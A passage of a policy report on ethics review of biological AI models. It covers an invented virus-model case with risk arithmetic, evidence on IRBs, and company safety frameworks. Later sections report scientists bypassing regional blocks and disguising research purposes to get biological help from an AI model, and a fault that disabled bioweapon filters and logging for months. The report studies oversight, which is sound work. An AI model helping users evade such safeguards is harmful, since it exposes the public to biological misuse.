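Jordan warns that if researchers cannot appeal, some will become frustrated and deliberately evade the rules. Appeals should go to different people, unlike in China, where the committee that made the decision also hears the appeal. But appeals correct only wrongful refusals, because the people endangered by a wrongly approved project will probably never hear of it. A national panel could look for wrongful approvals by checking a random sample of approved projects.

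Stanford's panel can only make recommendations, but researchers receive no money until the review process ends. The panel supported every proposal in its first year, so those results don't show what happens when a researcher and the panel fail to agree.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military uses of AI, that ethics reviews should have the power to veto projects. They think that without this power, reviews let institutions document a danger and then carry on. The veto would apply only above thresholds set in advance, and a group would have to agree to use it. Researchers could appeal, and people who objected to a project would be protected from retaliation.

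These limits would also suit biology, but another limit that Sahoo and colleagues propose would not. Their committee could block the transfer and use of a technology but not inquiry or publication. Publishing an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, also transfers the technology, so a committee that could not block publication could not stop the model's release.

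### An invented project: screening and triage

Suppose a university team asks a funder to pay for a genome model trained partly on viruses that infect humans. The team wants to predict which changes in circulating viruses would weaken existing vaccines, so manufacturers can update them sooner. The model could also generate new viral sequences, and the team plans to let anyone download it. The July 2026 federal policy would not require a review because the project is purely computational, but this funder requires one. The project and all the figures that follow are invented.

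The team first fills out a short questionnaire. The project has a peaceful purpose and a modest computing budget, and neither is a cause for concern. But the team also reports that the training data include data on viruses that infect humans, and that outsiders will be able to download the model.

The committee's chair and a biosecurity specialist then decide how closely to review the project. They compare it with existing tools, perhaps using the ratings in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. If the team had used only viruses that infect bacteria, two members might have cleared the project by email. The chair and specialist send it to the full committee because the model is meant to predict how human viruses evade immunity, and the team could not withdraw it after release.

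### Weighing the risk and the benefit

The committee first asks what the model would add to existing tools. If those tools already make similar predictions, releasing the model would add less risk but also less benefit, because vaccine makers could use the existing tools as easily as attackers could. Members should therefore account for existing tools when estimating both the risk and the benefit.

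The committee then separates prediction from generation. Pandora Report's *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research* (2024) argues that research on pathogens that are unlikely to evolve naturally has smaller benefits. By that standard, predicting the next variant of a circulating virus is more valuable than generating viruses that would probably never arise in nature. Most of this project's benefit comes from prediction, though generation may create much of the risk.

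Finally, the members roughly estimate that a freely available model would save 20 lives through earlier vaccine updates. They assume an attack would kill a million people, but their guesses about the chance that the model would cause one range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. The expected toll is therefore between 0.1 and 100 deaths.

One alternative is managed access, which means giving a model only to users whose identity and purpose somebody has checked. Suppose this would remove 90% of the risk but also a quarter of the benefit, because some honest users would give up or fail the checks.

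| Decision | Expected result if the risk is low (1 in 10 million) | Expected result if the risk is high (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the project | No lives saved or lost | No lives saved or lost |
| Let anyone download the model | About 20 lives saved | 80 lives lost |
| Allow managed access | About 15 lives saved | 5 lives saved |

Managed access is better than refusal in both cases. It is better than open release only if the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 180,000, and the committee doesn't know whether it is. But wrongly choosing open release would be the much worse mistake. It would lose 85 more lives than managed access if the risk is high, while managed access would lose about five more than open release if the risk is low.

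The result also depends on how well the checks work. At the high estimate, managed access is better than refusal only if it removes at least 85% of the risk. The committee can find out a good deal about the security of a server, even though its members may never agree on the chance of an attack.

### Reducing the risk

Evo's developers left out viruses that infect humans. This team can't do that without defeating the project's purpose, but it can leave out viruses unrelated to the vaccines it hopes to improve.

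The team could also keep the model on its own server and let approved users send it questions. Brase told the National Academies workshop that partial access is hard to arrange for a biological design system, and that once anybody has access to a product, "it's out of your control". A team does lose control of a downloaded copy, but if it hosts the model itself, it can record what people ask, close suspicious accounts and offer predictions without letting users generate sequences.

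NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) could help a committee decide who should have access to a tool. It bases the level of access on the tool's risk and suggests ways to verify users' identities and judge whether they are legitimate. The committee should make sure that a researcher at a small laboratory in a poor country can pass these checks, because such countries might most need a better vaccine.

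### The decision and later reviews

The committee lets the team train the model on a secure system but does not yet approve its release. It sets conditions that depend on what later tests show, an approach that several people at the National Academies workshop favoured:

- If independent testers find that the model adds nothing important to what public tools can do, the team may release it openly.
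- If it predicts immune evasion clearly better than those tools, the team must keep it on the server and check its users.
- If it shows a dangerous ability that nobody expected, the team must restrict access to a few named people and return to the committee at once.

The team may appeal to a national panel. During the appeal, the team can continue training the model but may not release it, since a successful appeal would be pointless if the model were already public.

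Six months later, independent testers find that the model predicts better than existing tools but is poor at generating plausible viruses. The committee allows managed access only to the predictions.

The committee then reviews the project every year, and sooner if the team adds training data, someone steals the model or a user behaves suspiciously. In Stanford HAI's *Urgent Call for AI to “Do No Harm” in Biomedicine* (2023), the ethics fellow Carole Federico argues that somebody must check how a medical AI tool performs after developers fine-tune it (train it further on new data). Her concern was safety and bias in patient care, but fine-tuning can also give a virus model dangerous abilities.

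A later review should also examine the committee's predictions. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that approval beforehand is not enough, partly because some researchers treat it as a formality. In this case the committee could compare the number of honest users with its forecast and see whether the access checks had turned away people who needed the model. If an equally capable model had become freely available elsewhere, the restrictions might no longer be worthwhile, and the committee could relax them.

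### Where two reasonable committees could disagree

Another committee could read the same application and allow open release. Its members might put the chance of an attack at one in a million, because an attacker would still need laboratory skills that most people lack. Using the figures above, they would expect open release to save about 19 lives and managed access about 15. The available evidence is also consistent with a chance of 1 in 50,000, which the first committee might settle on, perhaps because its members worry more about trained insiders. That committee would expect managed access to save about 13 lives and open release to save none.

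The committees could also agree on every number and still reach different decisions. One might give up more benefit to avoid a single large disaster, while the other might give more weight to the scientists whom managed access would exclude.

Defined criteria would require both committees to answer the same questions and give their reasons, but would not provide the missing probability or settle how much a society should fear a catastrophe. Without a common limit on acceptable risk, a team with members at both universities would have a reason to apply to the more permissive committee.

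## Do review committees prevent harm, and what do they cost?

Nobody has measured how much harm review committees prevent, either for IRBs, which have reviewed American research on people for half a century, or for the newer committees that review dangerous biology. Researchers and auditors have instead studied what committees discuss, how often they disagree, how long they take and whether they keep proper records. These studies contain little evidence about disasters, but they give some idea of how a committee for AI research would behave.

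### What researchers know about IRBs

Abbott and Grady's *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011) was the first published review of the studies on how American boards work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that there was still no validated measure of how well a board protects the people in a study. It cited four systematic reviews as evidence, including Abbott and Grady's.

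A board's effect is hard to measure partly because the board is only one of several safeguards. If nobody is harmed in a drug trial, the reason might be the board, the company, the doctors or luck. GAO adds that it is unclear how a board's review contributes to protection, and that there is little funding to study this.

When federal officials asked what an effective board would look like, SACHRP (2023) borrowed a definition in which well-trained members deliberate carefully and protect participants without overburdening researchers. It conceded that the available measures, such as inspections, accreditation and staff training, are only proxies for effectiveness. Members might complete their training and still be too overworked to review a proposal properly. In *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight*, Abdirisak describes the first systematic analysis of ten measures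 of IRB quality and remarks that boards rarely face the scrutiny they apply to researchers.

Charles Lidz and colleagues observed 20 review panels at ten large medical institutions reviewing 104 studies. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that the panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88% of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, and 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not cover ways to reduce that risk.

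A board that doesn't discuss an issue in a meeting may have dealt with it beforehand, so these figures could make the boards look more careless than they were. They are still a bad sign for anyone who wants IRBs to review population risk. Because a genome model has no consent form to review, nearly all of a board's work would be comparing risks with benefits and finding ways to reduce the risks, which many of these boards didn't discuss.

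GAO has also tested boards directly. In 2009 its investigators made up a medical device and sent a plan for testing it to three independent boards, which have no tie to an institution that does or pays for research. One board approved the plan and later closed.

Three boards are far too few to estimate a failure rate. But the method is better than any of the proxies, because the investigators knew the right answer in advance. An auditor could test an AI research committee the same way, by submitting a fictitious genome model with an obvious hazard in its training data or release plan.

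### One study before many boards

Two committees could reasonably disagree about a genome model, as the invented project showed, and real boards disagree about much simpler cases. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported seeking approval for a single low-risk study, designed to qualify for expedited review, at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Ten sites expedited it, 31 sent it to the full board, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky.

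Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The team spent about 4,680 hours on the process, or roughly 109 hours per site. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the consent form's wording. Only 12% asked for any change to procedure or substance. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

This is one study from the early 2000s, and a team with an easier experience would have had less reason to write about it. Still, the disagreement is hard to explain away, because all 43 sites belonged to the same department, applied the same federal rules and reviewed the same plan. Committees would probably differ at least as much over a virus-design model, since its risks are much harder to judge than those of an observational study in a clinic.

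Silberman and Kahn (2011) examined the wider evidence on burdens in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*. They found it inconclusive except for research at several centres, where review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome. They also found that the United States had no national system for gathering evidence on how review affects research. So although many researchers complain about delay, its extent is unknown.

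Since 2020, the government has dealt with the worst of this problem by requiring approval from only one IRB for most federally funded studies that involve more than one American institution. A university consortium building one genome model should have the same arrangement, since several reviews would multiply the delay.

### What inspectors look for

About 2,300 IRBs operate in the United States. Between 2010 and 2021, OHRP inspected an average of seven a year, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an average of 133. According to GAO, OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections, while the FDA found a problem serious enough for official action in only 4% of its inspections. The two rates are not directly comparable, because OHRP's includes any noncompliance, while the FDA's leaves out many lesser problems that boards may correct voluntarily.

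Among the boards that the FDA formally warned or restricted, the most common failings were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. SACHRP notes that inspectors tend to concentrate on easily measured administrative matters, such as whether enough members attended a meeting. Good records are needed to check a board's decisions afterwards, but a board could keep them and still approve a dangerous study.

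The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended in 2023 that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) look for ways to measure whether review boards protect people. Federal bodies had made similar recommendations since 1998. HHS held public meetings, consulted experts and discussed four approaches. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had not adopted any new measure. In December 2025, HHS's Office for Human Research Protections told GAO that staff cuts were slowing its work on better inspection data. The FDA calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times the current number.

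A new system of committees for AI research would also need inspectors. The government should be wary of creating hundreds more boards if it cannot afford to check the ones it already has.

### The record on dangerous biology

Outsiders have had less chance to study institutional biosafety committees. Now that these committees must publish their minutes, researchers can begin to compare how they handle similar experiments. The minutes record a committee's reasons and its assessment of the risks, but researchers cannot tell from them how many accidents the committee's conditions prevented.

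Federal review of the riskiest pathogen research has covered few proposals. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) examined HHS's 2017 framework for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. By September 2022, the departmental review panel had considered three proposals, all involving influenza. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) puts the total at four by July 2025. Researchers made three of the four acceptable by changing them or removing parts, and the fourth received no funding.

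Over much the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the pathogens and toxins on the government's dual-use list. Very few proposals reached the panel, about one every two years. The two figures come from different policies, so dividing one by the other would not give a true rate of referral.

That might mean the framework was well aimed, since few experiments could produce a pandemic virus, or that the agencies missed some proposals they should have referred. They had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but GAO found that HHS had set no standard for what that meant. Officials could therefore interpret the rule differently, and HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should.

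The four cases are good evidence that review changes projects. In two of them, the panel recommended changes intended to raise the benefits and lower the risks. Nobody knows what the original experiments would have led to, so we can't tell whether those changes prevented any harm.

Outsiders can check little of this. HHS agencies report to the White House on the dual-use projects they support, including the risks they found and the measures taken to reduce them, but they do not publish this information. FDA officials told GAO that they were not required to publish it. Officials at two other HHS agencies supported releasing general figures, such as how many projects reviewers had turned down because of risk. GAO recommended that HHS publish more, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

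A committee for AI projects could publish such totals without telling an attacker anything useful. The totals would also show how much ordinary research the committee delays, which is one of the critics' questions.

### Why a quiet decade proves little

For common harms, researchers could in principle compare the number of injuries in studies that went through different kinds of review. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison. Suppose that without review, research would cause one catastrophe a century on average, and that review halves the rate. The chance of no catastrophe in 20 years would be about 82% without review and 90% with it.

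Twenty years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence that review works. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that it works should raise that estimate only to about 52%. A single catastrophe wouldn't settle the question either, since one could happen even under a good system.

Engineers often study near misses when disasters are too rare to provide enough data. For laboratories, the equivalent would be spills, infections and containment failures. But the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that reporting requirements vary, some incidents are never reported outside the institution where they happened, and no single repository collects the rest. A national register would help with accidents but less with misuse, because someone who tries and fails to cause harm with a downloaded model has no reason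 to report the attempt.

GAO avoids the problem by judging how a system is designed. It uses a list of five features for overseeing activities in which accidents are unlikely but could do widespread damage, and has applied it to nuclear safety and to oil and gas. Overseers should share key information, be able to carry out reviews, have enough technical experts, be separate from the people they oversee, and have the power to enforce their requirements. The 2017 framework did not fully meet this standard. For example, the panel's recommendations did not bind the agency that paid for the research.

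The list is useful for comparing proposals. The IREs, for instance, would score poorly on independence. But a system could have all five features and still prevent no harm if attackers use projects it doesn't review.

### The case against the boards

The legal scholar Carl Schneider, the physician Simon Whitney and the historian Zachary Schrag are among the best-known critics of IRBs. Their main complaints are that delays lead to deaths, that boards keep extending their remit, and that paperwork replaces judgement.

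In 2011, Whitney and Schneider proposed a simple way to estimate how many people die because ethics review delays research. For a treatment known to save lives, they multiply the length of the delay caused by review by the number of lives the treatment saves each year. If a treatment saves 2,000 lives a year and review delayed it by six months, 1,000 people died because of the delay. Nobody can name these people, but that is also true of the people whom review is supposed to save from a catastrophe.

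The arithmetic is sound, but multiplying the average wait by the number of studies would overstate the harm from delay. The calculation starts from a treatment that worked, and most studies do not lead to one. Review also delays a treatment only if everything else was ready. A team still hiring staff or waiting for equipment may lose no time while the committee deliberates.

Dual-use oversight has also caused long delays. When the government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two other kinds of virus in October 2014, NIH identified 21 affected projects or awards. Two of them received approval to continue under the new departmental review in 2018, more than three years after the pause began. Most of that time was spent designing a policy rather than judging the two projects, but requiring review before the reviewers are in place still amounts to a moratorium.

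It is hard to say what the public lost in those years, because the benefits of the riskiest biological research are disputed, as are its dangers. GAO reviewed literature from 2019 to 2024 and interviewed eight experts. It found that this kind of research had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far the research had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

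Schrag complains that rules written for medical experiments have spread to fields they do not suit, such as history and anthropology. In *EthicAlly* (2025), Grohmann, who heads a research ethics committee in Austria, cites Schrag's work for objections that go back to the 1960s: boards apply principles too rigidly, lack expertise in particular fields, and let bureaucratic compliance replace real ethical debate. Other critics call the spread of review "ethics creep".

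A committee created to review work on pandemic viruses could expand its remit in the same way. After a few quiet years, its members might ask about ordinary protein models, then about bias or energy use, and each question would seem reasonable on its own. Schrag's complaint also counts against the proposal to have IRBs review population risk, because that would apply procedures designed for patients to researchers who study gene sequences. It is weaker against a specialist committee whose remit is fixed in law.

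The complaint about paperwork has the best evidence. The panels Lidz studied nearly always discussed the consent form but often did not weigh the risks, and the boards Green studied mostly corrected wording. Inspectors most often punished failings in record-keeping. These findings agree even though they come from different places and methods. Reviewers with too many proposals to read will tend to focus on whatever is easy to check.

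### Lighter review and invisible deterrence

Supporters of review can answer much of this by pointing out that most projects need little of it. The Common Rule and Jordan's plan for AI research both spare low-risk projects a full review, and the latest revision of the rule exempted more studies. Somebody still has to sort the projects, though, and that can go wrong. Green reports that 31 boards gave full review to a study designed for expedited review. This is another reason to sort AI projects by asking factual questions about their training data.

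Deadlines also help, such as the 90-day target for national review in the 2026 federal policy, but a target has little effect unless the rules specify what happens when the committee misses it. Automatic approval would protect researchers from delay, but a dangerous model could be released because the committee was short of staff. Automatic refusal would let the committee block a project by ignoring it. For most AI projects, a sensible compromise would be to let training begin when the deadline passes but still require a decision before release.

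Software could do some of the preparation. Grohmann built a system that reads a social scientist's proposal and returns a report on its ethical problems in 30 to 60 seconds. Grohmann intends it to help applicants improve their plans before a committee sees them, not to replace the committee. Better applications should need fewer rounds of correction, but they would not help a committee judge a danger that the applicant had missed.

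Review may also prevent harm through deterrence. A researcher who knows that a committee will ask about misuse may drop the most hazardous part of a plan before writing it down. These changes leave no record, so counting refusals understates what the committee achieves. A low refusal rate, such as the German committees' 7%, could mean that review is ineffective or that the prospect of review has already improved the applications.

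This is plausible, and most of the researchers who answered the Ethics and Society Review's survey said the review had influenced their designs. But anyone could use the same argument to defend a committee that does nothing, so it needs testing. A funder could introduce review in half of its programmes a year before the rest, then compare the research plans from the two halves. If teams facing review more often left dangerous viruses out of their training data or restricted access to their models, that would be evidence of deterrence. The trial would measure safer behaviour because catastrophes are too rare to count.

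### Promoting the benefits as well

Even a fast and accurate committee would not bring about research that nobody has proposed. In *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025), Lu and Lewis argued that the term "dual-use" pushes governments into a reactive policy, in which officials weigh total risks against total benefits and try to prevent the worst outcomes while losing as few of the benefits as possible. Lu and Lewis want governments to pursue the benefits directly as well.

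Their main proposal is public money for work the market neglects, such as new antibiotics and treatments for extremely rare diseases. They also want projects on the scale of the Human Genome Project, for example a programme to sequence the plants, animals and microbes on American public lands and train models on the results. Governments would watch for uses of AI whose benefits could arrive sooner, and would train people who understand both biology and computing. The public would help make the hard choices between risk and benefit.

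Lu and Lewis say plainly that protecting biosecurity requires hard choices. Their argument doesn't settle which models a committee should restrict, since even an antibiotic-design model that deserves public money could need limits on who may download it. But it does show that a government that only sets up committees will tend to count the harm it avoids and overlook the medicines it never funded.

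One of their ideas would reduce the work of review. They suggest that governments define standard tests for dangerous abilities and offer them centrally, because leaving every developer to devise its own tests can burden innovation. A university team would then send its model to a national testing centre before release, and its review committee could compare the results with those of other models. Lu and Lewis warn that computers alone cannot fully assess a new design from a biological model, and that making the design to test it may be dangerous.

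### How rarity produces false alarms

Even an accurate committee would have the same trouble with false alarms as software that screens preprints, because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose researchers propose 10,000 projects in a year, and ten of them are dangerous. A committee reviews them all, catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would find nine dangerous projects, miss one and raise about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the projects it flagged would be dangerous.

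Such a committee would see more than 50 harmless projects for every dangerous one it flagged. Its members might stop taking their own warnings seriously, and researchers would have good reason to consider the process a nuisance.

Now suppose teams first fill in a short factual questionnaire. Only those that train models on data about viruses that infect humans, or meet some similarly narrow condition, go to the committee. Suppose 200 projects qualify, including nine of the ten dangerous ones, and the committee is as accurate as before. Suppose also that each review takes a week and a flagged project is delayed another three months.

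| | Review of every project | Review after a narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Projects reviewed | 10,000 | 200 |
| Dangerous projects found | 9 | About 8 |
| Dangerous projects missed | 1 | About 2 |
| False alarms | About 500 | About 10 |
| Share of flagged projects that are dangerous | Under 2% | About 46% |
| Research time lost | About 320 project-years | About 8 project-years |

The trigger removes 98% of the false alarms but misses roughly one more dangerous project. The example slightly overstates the benefit, because harmless projects that involve human viruses look more like dangerous ones, and the committee would probably flag more than 5% of them. Even if it flagged 30% of them, there would be about 57 false alarms instead of 500.

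Whether it is better to review every project or only those that meet the narrow trigger depends on how much harm a missed project would do. Suppose the committee halves the danger of every dangerous project it finds, and each project-year of delay loses a tenth of a life in benefits. If a dangerous project is expected to cause one death, reviewing everything saves 4.5 lives and loses 32, while the narrow trigger saves about four and loses less than one. If it is expected to cause 100 deaths, reviewing everything is slightly better, saving a net 418 lives or so against 404. Under these assumptions, reviewing everything becomes the better choice when the expected toll exceeds roughly 70 deaths per dangerous project.

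The critics' case is therefore sound against broad review of modest dangers but much weaker against narrow review of grave ones. Narrow review, however, depends on a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger caught only five of ten dangerous projects, even a perfect committee would never see the other five.

Checking the trigger afterwards is also hard. In the example, one of the 9,800 projects that skip review is dangerous, and an auditor who examined 100 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of picking it. Fictitious applications like those GAO sent to IRBs would be a better test, because the auditor would know how many the questionnaire should flag.

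## Can institutional review reach companies and freely downloadable models?

Even a well-chosen trigger for review works only where someone has to apply it. A common objection to campus review is that the most capable AI models come from companies, which answer to no university committee, and that anyone can download many of the others. This objection is strong for general-purpose chatbots but much weaker for specialised biological models, most of which are built at universities.

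### Why researchers obey an IRB

An IRB's decisions have force because other organisations can withhold funding, drug approval or publication from researchers who ignore them. Federal agencies will not fund human-subjects research without the required IRB approval. The FDA requires IRB approval for most clinical trials of new drugs, even those funded entirely by companies, so a company that skipped review would struggle to bring its drug to market. Medical journals commonly ask authors to confirm that an ethics committee approved the study.

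The United States brings private companies under institutional review through drug approval, but it has no equivalent for AI. A developer needs no federal licence to release a model. The FDA does eventually review medicines designed with AI, but it judges whether they are safe and effective for patients, not who else could use the model.

Journals have less influence too, because a company can publish a model on its own website with a technical report. In its July 2026 policy, the U.S. government suggests only that editors "could consider" a stricter review of manuscripts on potential DGOF research.

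That leaves money, which is a strong lever at universities and a weak one at AI companies funded by investors and customers.

### How far federal money reaches

An institution with even one federal life-sciences grant must check all its life-sciences research against the July policy's definitions, whoever pays for it. It must also tell its main federal funder every year about any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF research. The U.S. government counts companies as research institutions, so a biotechnology firm with such a grant has the same duties as a university.

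Those duties are lighter for the private work. The institution must find and report it, but the national review body examines only projects that a federal agency is considering funding.

A company without federal life-sciences money has no binding duty. The U.S. government "strongly encourages" it to set up equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its eligibility for future funding and contracts. That warning may worry firms that hope to sell to the government, but few others. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all DGOF research by American organisations would take further legislation, and it has asked an interagency group to explore options for privately funded work.

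A law that only extended the policy to every company would still miss most AI research, because the policy covers very little purely computational work. Funding agencies could probably correct this for their own grant holders by adding a condition to grants for high-risk models. Covering everyone else would require an act of Congress.

### What AI companies do instead

The largest AI companies have written their own rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first set in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In these frameworks, companies list dangerous abilities, commit to testing their models for them, and describe the safeguards they will add if a model has them.

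The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of rare specialists and the resulting weapon could do damage comparable to COVID-19. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

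Much of the biological testing before a model's release consists of benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up around 40% of the biological tests in Anthropic's published model documents, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are cheap and make it easy to compare models, but the trials with novices showed that right answers don't always lead to success in a laboratory. Better tests are slow and costly, and some would be too dangerous to run. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told the Financial Times (2026) that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a bioweapon.

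Companies also control who can use the most sensitive features. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run programmes that vet users, and Anthropic's Fable model passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considers safer. In plans from 2024, Anthropic said it would judge partners who wanted looser safeguards by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their project (Anthropic, 2026). An IRB makes a similar judgement when it considers the value of a study.

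Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that the company could "piggyback" on drug companies' existing protocols for dangerous biological material. Those protocols may not help much with misuse, since a firm can contain a virus well but have no procedure for deciding who should see a design. Still, AI companies could give review committees leverage they now lack. If a company required a committee's approval before it unlocked restricted features for a laboratory, researchers would have a practical reason to seek review, even with no federal grant at stake.

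Vetting and monitoring can reach people whom no American committee could. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had banned working scientists in five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons, though it could not "assert that they intended harm". Users had bypassed regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. In one case, a user wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function work on the chikungunya virus. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity.

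A funder's committee might have seen the chikungunya proposal eventually, but the company saw it while somebody was still writing it. However, the company had to infer the scientists' purpose from their messages, whereas a committee can ask for the full plan and talk to the people involved.

### How independent is a company's review?

The people who run an AI company have an interest in releasing its models. Most of an IRB's members usually work for the institution, so it is not fully independent either, but the researcher does not choose them, and university officials cannot approve a study the IRB has refused. At Anthropic, the chief executive can approve a release based on the company's own assessment. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other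 companies' models are dangerous anyway.

A company can also change its own criteria. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that three months later, the company said its models might significantly help relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold.

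The new wording may well describe the danger better. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a reasonable main scenario, though he worries about looking at only one path to a weapon. He also expects any leading AI company to adjust a threshold once a seemingly harmless model has crossed it. An IRB cannot adjust its criteria this way, because federal regulations set them.

Outside reviewers can correct some of this bias. Anthropic wants reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and shows them a nearly unredacted risk report. They can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential details, but they cannot stop a release. The company must commission such a review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. A model could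 therefore cross the biological threshold without triggering a compulsory outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review at any time, but had not done so for the August 2026 report.

Outside reviewers can criticize a company bluntly even without a veto. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report about models that automate research. With access to unpublished material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) later expected the company to revise the public version.

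SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological dangers, has also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of a later model's release, cites SecureBio's work as an example of what should happen each time, in which an assessor sees all the unpublished data, asks follow-up questions and publishes conclusions. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks for Mythos 5.1, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other dangers. The critics agreed that the model probably fell short of the new-weapons threshold, but they were uneasy that the finding relied on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

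Reviewers in this small field often have other business with the companies they review. SecureBio, for instance, also supplies data to AI developers (Mueller and Donoughe 2026, *SecureBio AI*). Commercial IRBs have a similar conflict of interest because they earn fees from the companies whose studies they review. A government could reduce both conflicts by choosing the reviewer itself and charging the company.

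| | Independence | Power to refuse | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Members usually work for the institution, but at least one does not | Can refuse a study, and officials cannot overrule it | Usually nothing |
| Company framework and testing | The company assesses its own model | Executives can stop a release, but the company can rewrite the rules | Regular reports, with some details removed |
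| Vetted access | The company assesses its customers | Can refuse or ban a user | Selected cases |
| Outside review at Anthropic | Reviewers have no financial interest, but the company selects them | None | The reviewers' findings |

Company frameworks make more information public than IRBs do, as the August 2026 report shows. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not work for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The same fault switched off the logging of suspicious conversations. When staff later searched the records, they found no clearly concerning misuse. The company changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" because its earlier report had overlooked these platforms.

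Few IRBs would publish an account like that. But the case also shows how little a reviewer can learn from documents alone, because no reader of the February report could have found a fault that the company itself had missed. An IRB can send someone to observe a study, and a reviewer of AI companies would need a similar right to inspect their systems.

### What the law requires

California has made some of these voluntary promises legally binding. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change. All covered developers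 must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those above the revenue threshold face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

SB 53 still lets a company change a weapons threshold, but the company must publish its reasons. No official has to approve a model before its release, so the law resembles company reporting rules more than an IRB.

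The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules, and in serious cases it can have a model restricted or withdrawn. But the Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to most research done before a model goes on the market.

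Both laws mostly miss specialised biological models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that training took between 10^17 and 10^24 operations for the models whose developers disclosed enough to make an estimate. The largest used about a tenth of the computing that triggers the European presumption and a hundredth of the Californian threshold. Epoch AI also thinks that data limits these models more than computing does, so a small model could be dangerous. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only if it is general-purpose, and a tool that predicts how viruses mutate probably isn't.

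As of 16 November 2026, Congress had passed no law giving the federal government broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June, Anthropic proposed a law that would require leading developers to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Amodei went further in an essay that the blogger cremieux quotes in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. That would give the government a power over AI models close to the FDA's power over drugs.

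Export controls may already allow a cruder version of this. Cremieux writes that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, and that the company took the model down. If this account is right, the government can halt a model quickly, but an export order involves no committee, published criteria or weighing of medical benefits. It also works only while the company controls the model.

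### Models that anyone can download

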